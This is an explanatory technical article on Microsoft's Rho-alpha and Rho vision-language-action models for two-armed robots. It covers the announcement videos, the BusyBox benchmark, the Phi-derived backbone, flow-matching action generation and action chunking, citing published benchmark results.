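# Rho-alpha, Microsoft's robot control model: how it is built, adapted, corrected and tested

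## What Microsoft announced and the ideas needed to follow it

Rho-alpha (ρα) is an AI model that controls two-armed robots. It takes a person's instruction in everyday language, along with camera images and touch-sensor readings from the robot, and turns them into control signals for the arms. Microsoft Research announced it on 21 January 2026 in *Advancing AI for the physical world* (2026), which introduced it as Microsoft's first robotics model derived from Phi, the company's series of compact models that work with images and text. The industry calls this kind of work physical AI. Microsoft Research's *Physical AI research* (2025) defines the term as covering systems that sense their surroundings, act on them with robotic tools and learn from doing so.

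Microsoft calls Rho-alpha a "VLA+" model. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and an instruction into robot movements. The plus sign stands for two additions, a sense of touch and learning from the feedback people give while the robot is working. In January, the model already had touch, with force sensing to follow, but Microsoft was still "working toward" learning from feedback. Microsoft's later product page, *Rho-Alpha*, used stronger wording about this. Microsoft's reason for both additions is that robots able to adjust to changing situations and people's preferences will be more useful and more trusted by the people who work with them.

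In January, organisations could apply to an early access programme for the model, but the public could not download it. Microsoft said that Rho-alpha would later come to Foundry, its platform for AI models.

### The videos

Microsoft published nine short videos of Rho-alpha carrying out commands, all at real-time speed. Six of them feature the BusyBox, a device that Microsoft researchers built for testing robots. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, describe it as a 3D-printed box of six interlocking modules, which carry coloured buttons, sliders, a knob, switches, pluggable wires and a display. The six commands were:

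- "Push the green button with the right gripper"
- "Pull out the red wire"
- "Flip the top switch on"
- "Turn the knob to position 5"
- "Rotate the BusyBox clockwise"
- "Move the top slider to position 2"

The commands in the videos are less free-form than they may look. Fortier and colleagues recorded 1,993 examples of people steering a robot through BusyBox tasks and labelled them with a fixed set of instruction templates. The button, knob and slider commands in the videos match those templates word for word, and the rest come close. Microsoft did not say whether Rho-alpha had trained on BusyBox recordings before the filming, so a viewer cannot tell whether the robot was coping with an unfamiliar object or repeating practised movements. This matters because when Fortier and colleagues trained two other strong models on one arrangement of the modules, both did reasonably well on that arrangement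 but much worse when the modules were rearranged.

The remaining three videos show a pair of UR5e arms, a common industrial model from Universal Robots, fitted with touch sensors. In one, the robot has to pick up a power plug and put it into the bottom socket of a surge protector. In another, it places a tray into a toolbox and closes the lid, and in the last, it takes the tray out again and sets it on a table. According to Microsoft's caption, the right arm had difficulty getting the plug into the socket, and a person helped it with real-time guidance. The plug video is therefore evidence that a person can rescue a failing attempt, but not that Rho-alpha can plug something in unaided. Another clip, with no command attached, accompanies a statement that Microsoft was also evaluating the model on humanoid robots.

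Microsoft gave no success rates, model size or description of the architecture, but promised a technical description "in the coming months". Without success rates, the videos show only that the robot did each of these things at least once. They don't show how many attempts the filming took, or how often the robot would succeed if someone moved the box. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI* similarly noted that the design's effectiveness was still being evaluated.

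Two days later, Andrey Kolobov, a principal research manager at Microsoft Research, described part of the architecture in TechTalks' *Microsoft’s new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* (2026). The model has a large part for images and language and a much smaller part for movement, and touch readings go straight to the smaller part. The article also lists limits that the announcement left out. Rho-alpha handles only manipulation, so it cannot drive a robot's wheeled base or control a humanoid's body. Its training data comes mostly from two-finger grippers, so a robot with suction cups or a many-fingered hand would need additional data.

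### From scripted robots to models that move

Plugging in a phone charger is a good example of what such a model is for. A conventional factory robot can do it very well if an engineer bolts the power strip in place, makes sure that every charger arrives in the same position, and programs the gripper's path. The arm then repeats that path all day. But the program contains only positions, with no information about the objects there. If someone nudges the strip by a centimetre, or the charger arrives upside down, the arm makes the same movement and pushes the prongs into solid plastic. Engineers can prevent such surprises on an assembly line, but not in a home, an office or a small workshop, where objects can be in too many positions to write a rule for each one.

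A vision-language model (VLM) supplies some of the missing understanding. It takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of the desk and the question "Which socket is free?", it might output "The second from the left." It can do this because it was trained on a very large number of images and texts, many of which contain chargers and sockets. It cannot move anything, because it outputs only text.

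A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to also output movements. The model receives a picture from the robot's cameras, the instruction and the current position of the arms, and returns the next short stretch of movement. The arms carry it out, and the cycle repeats. If someone nudges the power strip, the robot can adjust because the next picture shows the strip in its new place. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that Microsoft Research published eight months after the announcement, credits a 2023 system named RT-2 with establishing this approach. It also says that VLAs still have a low success rate on tasks they have never trained on.

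To learn movement, a model needs records of the exact path a gripper should take, for instance to insert a charger. The web is full of pictures of chargers but has hardly any such records, so people have to produce them. They mostly do this by teleoperation, which means steering a robot remotely by hand, for instance with a 3D mouse (a knob that the operator can push, pull and twist in every direction). A recording of one performance is called a demonstration. It contains the camera images, the arms' movements and the instruction the operator was carrying out.

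Recording good demonstrations takes some care. Before each attempt in the BusyBox recordings, Fortier and colleagues used a script to give the operator random settings for the sliders, knob and switches, and a place to put the box, because operators left to themselves might not have varied the starting position enough. Operators had to keep moving and finish within 20 seconds, or 45 if the task was to insert a wire. The team also recorded several hundred demonstrations starting from the awkward poses in which earlier versions of their models tended to get stuck. These were especially helpful for pulling wires and turning the knob.

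Demonstrations do not carry over easily from one robot to another. Roboticists use the word embodiment for a particular robot body, including its arms, grippers, cameras and control conventions. In the work of Bagaria and colleagues, for example, the UR AI Trainer has two UR5e arms and a control loop that runs 18 times a second, while the FR3 Duo has two seven-jointed Franka arms and takes commands 30 times a second. Both can plug in a charger, but their joints must turn through different angles to do it, their wrist cameras see the socket from different places, and their controllers may interpret the same command differently. A model that has learned the task on one embodiment therefore still has to learn how another moves.

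The usual remedy is finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here of the robot's intended task. The existing model has already learned something about what a plug is and how arms move, so the new examples need only supply what is missing. For plug insertion on the FR3 Duo, Bagaria and colleagues used about 150 demonstrations.

Finetuning is not always enough, and it often falls short on tasks that require inserting one object into another. Fortier and colleagues finetuned two VLAs, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, on their full set of demonstrations. Neither could consistently insert a BusyBox wire even one time in ten, and the team dropped that task from its comparison. This may help explain why Microsoft's January videos include a command to pull a wire out but none to push one in, and why the only plug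 insertion they show needed human help. Insertion is harder because the prongs go into the socket only if position and angle are both nearly exact, while a plug can be pulled out with a sloppy grip and a slightly wrong angle.

### Why two-handed work is hard

Rho-alpha specialises in bimanual manipulation, meaning tasks that use both arms. For example, a person plugging a charger into a loose power strip uses the other hand to stop the strip from sliding away. Bagaria and colleagues set their robot a version of this task in which one arm steadies a power strip while the other pulls an adapter out of it, turns the adapter round and inserts it into a second strip. The BusyBox switches also require two arms. They are so stiff that flipping one would push the whole box across the table, so one gripper has to brace the box while the other works the switch.

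Coordinating two arms is harder for a model than controlling each one separately. The model must command twice as many joints and grippers at every instant, and each arm's commands depend on the other's. If the bracing arm lets go early, the inserting arm misses, however well it moves. The arms can also collide because they share a workspace. Sometimes the model must also decide which arm should do what. For example, the BusyBox instruction to move a slider doesn't specify an arm. A mistake early in a long sequence, such as a poor grip on the adapter, may become visible only at the end, when the prongs meet the socket at the wrong angle.

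The reason to take on the difficulty is partly commercial. Kolobov told TechTalks that two arms can fold laundry, package food or assemble products faster and more robustly than one, so the robot gets more work done.

### Timeline

The announcement was one step in a longer programme, and the most detailed publications came after it.

- 2025: Microsoft researchers present the BusyBox at a workshop of the Conference on Robot Learning.
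- 21 January 2026: Microsoft Research announces Rho-alpha, publishes the videos and invites applications to the early access programme. The trade press, including The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026), carries the news the same day.
- February 2026: Fortier and colleagues release the BusyBox paper, with files for printing the device and the set of demonstrations.
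- July 2026: Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, publish a method by which a robot learns from human corrections. They test it on two UR5e arms and on the FR3 Duo, with plug insertion, toolbox packing and BusyBox tasks among the trials. The models they adapt come from elsewhere, chiefly π0.5 and a model named Cosmos-Policy.
- September 2026: Bagaria and colleagues publish the technical report on Rho, a family of VLAs for two-armed robots. Microsoft releases the models' weights, the trained numbers that anyone needs in order to run or finetune them. The family consists of a general model, Rho-base, and three versions for specific robots.
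- 23 September 2026: Potts (2026), in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?*, presents Microsoft Research findings that running a robot's AI on computers away from the robot can improve task success and efficiency.

### How Rho relates to Rho-alpha

It is fairly safe to infer that Rho is either Rho-alpha under a shorter name or its finished version, because so many of the surrounding details agree. Microsoft has not said so in its January announcement or on its Rho-alpha product page, and Bagaria and colleagues do not mention Rho-alpha in the introduction, related-work survey or conclusion of their paper on Rho.

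Several people are connected to both Rho-alpha and Rho. Kolobov, who explained Rho-alpha to the press in January, was the overall lead of Rho. In the Rho report's acknowledgements, the team thanks Ashley Llorens, the Microsoft executive quoted in the announcement, for sponsorship and guidance. It also thanks Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, who spoke in the announcement about producing training data in simulation, for his insights on that subject. Both models descend from Phi and were trained partly on simulated robot movements made with Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulation software. Bagaria and colleagues tested Rho on tasks also used with Rho-alpha, namely the BusyBox, plug insertion and packing a toolbox, the last with two UR5e arms. They also thank Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of Universal Robots, as a participant in the Microsoft Research Early Access Program. The January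 announcement had invited companies to join a programme of nearly the same name.

Rho and Rho-alpha differ in ways that count against treating them as one model. Rho takes no touch input, though touch was half of the case for Rho-alpha's "VLA+" label. Microsoft was evaluating Rho-alpha on humanoids, while the experiments on Rho use stationary pairs of arms. Their vision-language parts may also differ. The Rho team distilled theirs from a Phi model whose technical report came out in March 2026, two months after the announcement of Rho-alpha. A team can use a model before its colleagues publish it, so the date does not prove that Rho-alpha had a different foundation, but nothing in the announcement establishes that it had the same one.

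Rho is probably a later product of the same programme, and its report is probably the closest thing available to the technical description that Microsoft promised in January. The report describes methods that Rho-alpha probably shares in large part. Its figures, including model size and success rates, are for Rho, and Microsoft has published no equivalent figures for Rho-alpha. Neither model is related to *Rho-1* (2026), which another company, Reka, released on 5 October 2026 and which can also produce robot actions.

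## Building the vision and language part from the Phi models

The backbone of a VLA is the part that handles camera images and instructions. Microsoft has not said which Phi model Rho-alpha's backbone came from, but Bagaria and colleagues fully specify Phi-Phy, the backbone of Rho. Phi-Phy is a much smaller descendant of another Phi model, with extra training on questions about where things are and what has changed.

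### The Phi family

Since 2023, Microsoft's Phi researchers have concentrated on the quality of training material, so that a small language model can do work that would otherwise need a large one. The usual way to make a model more capable is to give it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more text. Rho-alpha's line of models begins with Phi-4, a 2024 language model trained on 400 billion distinct tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in models that take images, a patch of a picture. In 2025, Phi-4-Reasoning was trained on another 16 billion tokens to work through problems in steps. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B followed in March 2026 and added image input, using 200 billion tokens of pictures and text. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) contrast that figure with the more than one trillion tokens used to train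 Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 3.

Most of the data was public, and improving it took a lot of work. The team read samples from each dataset for five to ten minutes before deciding what to do with it. If the questions were good but many answers were wrong, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini to write new answers. If the questions were poor but the images were good, they kept the images and generated captions or simple questions for them. They dropped datasets whose images had basic faults. They also turned successive screenshots into exercises in spotting what had changed, which they expected to help both robots and software that operates a computer.

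### Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B

The model has three parts. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a desk and asks which socket is free. An image encoder, SigLIP 2, cuts the photograph into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Phi-4-Reasoning, then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and produces an answer.

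Engineers call this design mid-fusion. An alternative, early fusion, uses a single network to process image patches and words together from the start. Early fusion can relate text to images more closely, but it needs much more computation and data, so Aneja and colleagues decided against it.

Microsoft first trained the projector on 2 million examples and left the other two parts unchanged. It then trained all three parts on 62.8 million single-image examples, and finally on 3.2 million examples that covered long documents, sets of images and safety. About a fifth of the training data contained written-out reasoning. The rest carried a marker for a direct answer, because long reasoning adds delay and can worsen results on simple tasks such as captioning.

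The table gives some of the results, as percentages, next to two sizes of Qwen3-VL that Aneja and colleagues ran themselves.

| Test | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 83.3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 44.9 | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 76.0 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| ScreenSpot v2 (finding a named item on a screen) | 88.2 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

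Qwen3-VL-8B has about half as many parameters as Phi but scored higher on eight of the ten tests that the team ran. The results support the claim that Phi gets fairly close with a fifth or less of the multimodal training data, but not that careful data makes it the most accurate model for its size. Aneja and colleagues also argue that Phi is competitive with models that take ten times as long to answer.

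ScreenSpot is the test closest to what a robot has to do. The model must find the item a phrase refers to and return its coordinates, much as a robot must locate "the red wire" before pulling it.

### From 15 billion parameters to 4.68 billion

Bagaria and colleagues distilled Phi-Phy from this model, training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). They do not describe the procedure, so it is unclear which outputs the student had to match. They also give no scores for Phi-Phy on tests like those in the table, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the teacher's accuracy it kept. The two teams overlap. Neel Joshi, who led the work on Phi-Phy, is an author of both technical reports, as are Michael Harrison and Eduardo Salinas.

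Phi-Phy keeps the teacher's three-part design and has less than a third of its parameters:

- **Image encoder:** a version of SigLIP 2 called NaFlex, with 428 million parameters. It preserves an image's proportions and produces more tokens for larger images.
- **Projector:** two layers, with about 13 million parameters. It receives 1,152 numbers for each patch and returns 3,072.
- **Decoder:** a language model with 32 layers and the remaining 4.2 billion or so parameters. It represents every token, whether from a picture or a sentence, as 3,072 numbers.

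A separate network generates Rho's movements, and it reads the decoder's intermediate result after block 14 of 32. The last 18 blocks therefore have no direct part in controlling the arms. A chatbot uses the decoder's last layer to pick the next word, but Rho produces no words while it moves. The teacher's skill at written reasoning contributes to the movements only to the extent that it shaped the first 14 blocks.

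### Three cameras, 768 tokens

Rho takes up to three camera views, typically one of the whole scene and one from each wrist. The software resizes each view to 256 by 256 pixels, and the encoder divides it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each view therefore yields 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, one per patch, and three views yield 768. An instruction such as "Pull out the red wire" adds only a few more.

This is the smallest number of tokens that Phi-Phy's encoder can produce for an image. The largest is 3,600. Aneja and colleagues had found that raising the maximum from 2,048 to 3,600 tokens in a test version of their model with 5 billion parameters lifted its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses detailed, high-resolution screens, from 9.2% to 17.5%.

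Rho gives up that detail for speed. Three views at the maximum would come to 10,800 tokens, about 14 times as many as Rho uses. The decoder also compares tokens with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the token count. It would therefore increase almost 200-fold.

In the plug task, if the scene camera covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres and each patch about 6 centimetres. A plug's prong would then be only a pixel or two wide. The wrist cameras make up for some of the lost detail because they are much closer to the plug when the gripper is holding it.

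### Physical grounding data

Grounding means tying words to a particular place in an image. A model can caption a photograph "a power strip on a desk" without locating anything, but a robot told to use the bottom socket must locate that socket. Bagaria and colleagues judged that the teacher's training data put little emphasis on such physical relationships. They wanted Phi-Phy to learn them before training on recordings of robot movements, which are much scarcer.

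The final training mixture had 100 million records. About 6 million were additions chosen for robotics, and another 30 million covered general captioning, perception, checking whether an object is present, and pointing to items, many of them on screens. The 6 million came from three kinds of source:

- **Public datasets made for spatial tasks.** RoboPoint, for example, trains a model to point to an object or to a suitable spot in an image. RefSpatial includes pointing to vacant space, which a robot must find before it can put something down.
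- **Existing single-image questions rebuilt to use several images.** One example asks how many boats there are in all the images together.
- **Artificial charts and screens made for comparison.** The questions ask which picture is the odd one out, or what changed between two screenshots.

Some of this training data is only loosely "physical". Of the ten categories of multi-image question that Bagaria and colleagues list, most concern charts, screens or text, and only the one about counting objects plainly uses ordinary photographs. A robot with three cameras does have to relate several pictures and detect when a switch has flipped. It is unclear whether practice on bar charts helps with switches, because the team did not compare Phi-Phy with a version trained without the additions.

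There is some indirect evidence that a modest amount of targeted data can help. Aneja and colleagues trained their 5-billion-parameter test version on 1.6 million records, and it scored 48.2% on ScreenSpot v2. When they added 400,000 records from a dataset built for locating screen items, the score rose to 60.0%, while the maths results barely changed. However, the added data trained the same skill that the benchmark tests, which is easier than transferring a skill from screens to sockets. Bagaria and colleagues also found that mixing image-and-text questions into the robot training improved results, but that is a later stage of training.

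### A small backbone or a large one

The backbone must process the images and the instruction each time the robot needs a new stretch of movement. Until it finishes, the arm must either pause or continue with movements based on an older picture. A model with 15 billion parameters does roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as one with 4.68 billion. A larger backbone also takes up more memory, which leaves less for the action network.

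In return, a larger model makes fewer mistakes. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters cut Qwen3-VL's misses on ScreenSpot v2 by about a quarter, from 8.5% to 6.3%. A robot with a larger backbone would probably pick out the right socket more often, but it would not necessarily do better at the last few millimetres of an insertion, where image detail and movement quality matter more.

There is little evidence from robot tasks. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with several backbones, including two sizes of an image encoder called DINOv2. They used LIBERO, a set of 40 one-armed tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the lighting or camera position in those tasks. The DINOv2 version with 87 million parameters succeeded 95.5% of the time on LIBERO and 68.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The version with 304 million reached 96.3% and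 70.4%, so more than tripling the size added only about one point on LIBERO and two on LIBERO-Plus. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scored about the same on LIBERO but 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus. It differs from DINOv2 in much more than size, so the extra 11 points could have come from its different training.

Bagaria and colleagues did not test Rho with a larger backbone. To avoid the dilemma, they suggest having a large model such as GPT-6 Astra do the planning and direct a smaller VLA that moves the arms. Others have reported gains from this arrangement, but the team has not yet tried it with Rho.

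### A vision-language model or a video model

Besides choosing the model's size, the team had to choose what type of model to start from, and it could have used one that generates video. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a second family of robot models, called world-action models (WAMs), that predict future camera images and robot actions together.

The argument for them is that still pictures show little of how things move. In Nvidia's examples, a vision-language model does not learn what happens to a mug when the gripper closes, or how a towel folds. A video model has already learned much of this, so the robot recordings need only teach it how the arm's commands relate to those movements. Nvidia has its own video models to promote, but it also has experimental evidence. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that its model, DreamZero, generalised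 to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs in tests on real robots.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared the two families in simulation. They applied seven kinds of disturbance to one-arm tasks in LIBERO-Plus and two-arm tasks in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which they built. The table shows the percentage success rates of the VLA π0.5 and the best video-based model on each set of tasks.

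| Disturbance | Two arms: π0.5 | Two arms: LingBot-VA (video) | One arm: π0.5 | One arm: Cosmos-Policy (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Camera moved | 45.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Robot starts in another pose | 27.6 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 74.4 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Background | 71.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
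| Image noise | 64.9 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Extra objects | 56.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| All disturbances | 58.6 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 82.2 |

The video-based model did better than the VLA with two arms but worse with one. The two-arm result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 15.6 points under disturbance, but it already led by 13.7 points without any, so most of its lead came from being better at these tasks. It also did badly when the camera moved, which can happen in a workshop if someone knocks the stand.

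The comparison was also uneven because the models differed in size and training data, and because Zhang and colleagues finetuned π0.5 for the two-armed tasks themselves but used published versions of its competitors. They attribute π0.5's strong one-armed result to its varied robot and web data, which they think can make up for the lack of video training. They left out DreamZero, the model with the most striking claim, because its published version had been trained on private data for other robots, retraining it would have cost too much, and it needed more than 15 minutes to warm up.

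π0.5, the VLA, took 63 milliseconds to produce a stretch of movement, while the video-based models took at least 4.8 times as long. LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds in the setting meant for real robots, but the setting used for the two-armed tasks took 5.2 seconds to produce 32 commands. A robot that carries out 30 commands a second would finish those 32 in about one second, so its arms would be idle most of the time unless the model ran faster.

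Bagaria and colleagues say they chose a vision-language model because there were few controlled comparisons between vision-language and video models (they cite Zhang and colleagues), and because they could distil a backbone from Phi that already had some physical grounding. They also note that video models cost more to train and respond more slowly, because video produces long sequences of tokens. These are sensible reasons for a team at Microsoft, but they don't show that starting from Phi made Rho better.

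Later research suggests that the starting model may matter less than the debate implies. Yu and colleagues point out that VLAs and WAMs differ in three ways at once: the model they start from, whether training includes predicting the future, and whether the robot still makes such predictions when it is working. They separated these by adding a "foresight" term to the usual training loss:

L = L_action + λ × L_foresight

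L_action measures errors in the robot's movements, and λ sets the weight of L_foresight. To calculate L_foresight, the model uses the current picture to predict the encoding of one recorded moments later. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the real encoding, averaged over the image, so a perfect match gives zero. The team removes the predictor after training, so it does not slow the robot down.

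On LIBERO-Plus, foresight raised a vision-language backbone's score from 77.0% to 81.1%. It raised the score of a backbone taken from an image generator from 61.4% to 80.0%, compared with 65.3% when that backbone was trained to generate the future image itself. With foresight, the two backbones differed by about 18 tasks out of 1,506. Yu and colleagues caution that the backbones also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their original training. The results suggest that a model like Phi-Phy could gain some of the benefit of learning from video without becoming a video generator, but Rho's training does not include a foresight term.

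Video-based models are also getting faster. *ResWAM* (2026), published in November, reports a delay of 92 milliseconds for a model of this kind, the lowest in its comparison. That figure is not directly comparable with π0.5's 63 milliseconds because the test conditions differed. Cosmos-Policy took 390 milliseconds in Zhang and colleagues' test and 1,124 in *ResWAM*'s. But a delay of a tenth of a second would remove much of the practical objection raised by Bagaria and colleagues, who expect future Rho models to move to video backbones as the technology matures. One of the team, Jianlong Fu, had already built video-based versions of Rho, which were still under evaluation in September.

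## Producing arm movements with the action expert

A separate network called the action expert generates Rho's movements. It has 542 million parameters, about a ninth as many as Phi-Phy, and produces roughly a second of movement for both arms at a time. TechTalks also calls Rho-alpha's small movement network an action expert, but Microsoft has not said how that network generates movements, so the details below apply to Rho.

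### Numbers instead of words

A language model can control a robot arm by generating movements as tokens, the same way it generates text. RT-2 did this by dividing the range of each movement into small intervals, each with its own token, and producing the tokens one after another. This is slow, because one second of two-armed movement on the FR3 Duo takes 600 numbers in Rho's format, and a model that generated them one at a time would have to run its decoder 600 times.

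A network can instead output all the numbers at once. Regression, the simplest way to train it, penalises the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements. This trains the network to predict the average of the demonstrations, because that minimises the expected squared error. If half the operators carried a plug round the left side of a lamp and half round the right, the average path would run into the lamp. Rho uses flow matching, which generates one plausible movement instead of the average.

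*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices together: numbers or tokens, and a single pass or repeated refinement. The table gives the percentage success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks.

| | Single pass | Repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous numbers | 38.8 (regression) | 52.7 (flow matching) |
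| Tokens for intervals | 27.1, or 49.2 with guidance | 53.9 |

Guidance exaggerates the influence of the images and instruction on the prediction. Refinement made a large difference, but with it, it hardly mattered whether the model used numbers or tokens. Rounding did little harm because there were 512 intervals. If a movement can range over 20 centimetres, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide and the rounding error is at most 0.2 millimetres. Tokens caused a bigger problem in a single pass, which chooses each one independently and so can join the start of the left-hand route to the end of the right-hand one.

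These results, which appeared a month after the Rho report, suggest that precise control doesn't require continuous numbers, contrary to the common view. Generating the tokens in parallel also avoids RT-2's delay. Flow matching still looks like a sound choice for Rho, but tokens with refinement might have worked as well.

It is also unclear how often the lamp problem comes up. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) found few signs of it in standard simulated benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive. But *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which included more than 13,000 trials on real robots, found that flow matching did better. With the best format for describing movements, flow matching averaged 88.0 across real and simulated tasks, against 79.7 for regression. Flow matching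 may therefore help for reasons other than choosing between two routes.

### Why the model predicts a second at a time

An action chunk is a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts together. Rho's training chunks cover about one second, which is 30 movements on the FR3 Duo and 18 on the UR AI Trainer. The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk before the model predicts another. In the team's tests on RoboEval, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, Rho predicted 32 movements per chunk and the robot carried out 16 of them.

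During those 16 movements the arms follow a plan based on an old picture, yet robots usually do better this way. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of running models on simulated tasks. The table shows percentage success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 one-armed tasks, and on Tool Hang, a single high-precision task.

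| How the model chooses movements | LIBERO-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the current picture | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| In chunks | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| One at a time, from an older picture | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| One at a time, from a picture of randomly varying age | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, a model that made a new decision at every instant did even better than one that used chunks, provided that it worked from an older image. This counts against the common explanation that chunks succeed because they keep successive movements consistent.

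Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why an older picture helps. The first is that operators pause during a task. Someone opening a drawer, for example, tends to stop briefly after reaching the handle, perhaps to check the grip. The camera's view barely changes during the pause, so the current picture gives a model little indication of when to start pulling. A picture from before the pause gives a better indication, if operators usually wait for about the same time.

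The other reason is that a robot's errors build up. A slightly wrong movement leads to a picture unlike those in the demonstrations, which leads to a worse movement. An older picture was taken when less had gone wrong. In the worst case, if the physics is smooth and predictable, errors can grow as 2^H over H steps when the model uses the current picture, but only as (k + 1)^(H/k) when it uses chunks of k movements or pictures k steps old. For 20 steps and k = 10, errors can grow by a factor of about a million with the current picture, compared with 121 with chunks or older pictures.

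Neither reason explains the result on Tool Hang, where a fixed delay did much worse than chunking. Varying the delay at random closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking model works like an ensemble, a group of models whose different errors partly cancel out, because it has learned to predict each movement from pictures taken at many different intervals beforehand. Bagaria and colleagues cite this work to explain why they use chunks, but they have not compared Rho with a version that predicts single movements.

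### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a valid movement. To make a training exercise, the software takes a demonstrated chunk, draws random noise of the same size, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

x_t = t × noise + (1 − t) × action

At t = 1 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the blend, the time, the robot's current position and Phi-Phy's output. It has to predict the velocity, which is the direction from the action to the noise:

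velocity = noise − action

The training loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted velocity and the target velocity. When Bagaria and colleagues trained Rho for RoboEval, they drew eight blends for every training example, so the network trained on the same movement with different noise and at different times.

To generate a movement, Rho starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to t = 0. It does this in ten equal steps, a procedure known as Euler's method:

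new x = old x − 0.1 × predicted velocity

For example, one number in a chunk might specify how far the gripper should move to the right. If the demonstrated value is 0.4 and the noise is 1.0, the velocity is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the network predicts this velocity correctly, each step subtracts 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the number goes from 1.0 to 0.94, then to 0.88, and reaches 0.4 after ten steps.

In this example, one big step would have worked just as well, because the velocity never changes. Ten steps become useful when the demonstrations differ. Suppose half of them pass the lamp on the right, at 0.4, and half on the left, at −0.4. At t = 1 the input is pure noise and contains no information about the route, so the best prediction for the velocity is the noise minus the average action, or 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. A single big step would land on 0, in the middle of the lamp. A small step goes only to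 0.9, where the blend is slightly more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration than a left-hand one. The next prediction therefore leans slightly to the right, and the lean grows with each step. In ten steps, a perfectly trained network would move the starting value of 1.0 to 0.4, and a starting value of −1.0 to −0.4.

The starting noise thus helps to determine which movement comes out, and Rho's method of learning from human corrections makes use of this.

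The action expert must run once for each step, which takes time. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the movements the robot has just carried out instead of from noise. By default, Rho still starts from noise and takes ten steps.

### Describing a movement in ten numbers

For each arm and each moment in the chunk, Rho's training data contains ten numbers:

- **Position (3 numbers):** how far the gripper should be from where it was at the start of the chunk, along three axes.
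- **Rotation (6 numbers):** how far it should have turned since the start of the chunk.
- **Opening (1 number):** how wide open it should be. This is the actual opening, not a change.

Rho's six rotation numbers give the directions of two of the gripper's axes, with three numbers for each. The third axis is at right angles to both, so the first two determine it. Three numbers would be enough to describe a rotation, but they can change abruptly during a smooth turn. A compass bearing, for example, goes from 359 degrees to 0 as an object turns past north, so two nearly identical poses have very different numbers. With Rho's six numbers, a small turn always makes a small change, which is easier for a network to learn.

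Two arms need 20 numbers, which the software pads to 32. The padding leaves room for robots with other controls, and the training loss excludes it. The loss also excludes the unused positions when a robot's one-second chunk has fewer than 50 movements.

Position and rotation could instead be absolute, or relative to the previous movement. If a robot pushes a plug 3 centimetres forward in three equal movements, the absolute targets might be 41, 42 and 43 centimetres from the edge of the table. Targets relative to the previous movement would be 1, 1 and 1 centimetres, while Rho's chunk-relative targets would be 1, 2 and 3 centimetres.

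With absolute targets, the same push has different numbers at every spot on the table, so a model may memorise the spots in its demonstrations. Step-by-step targets avoid this, but their errors add up. If each movement is a millimetre too long, the last target in the example is 3 millimetres off, whereas a chunk-relative target with the same error is only 1 millimetre off. Bagaria and colleagues say they measure from the start of the chunk to avoid both problems.

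Feng and colleagues found support for both. They calculated that the total error of a chunk of k step-by-step movements can be up to about (2k + 1)/π times the prediction error, or 19 times for a chunk of 30. The factor is 1 for chunk-relative targets. On three tasks with a real one-armed robot, chunk-relative targets beat step-by-step ones by about 10 points on average. They also beat absolute targets when the model used flow matching and gripper positions, with an average score of 82.9 compared to 71.9.

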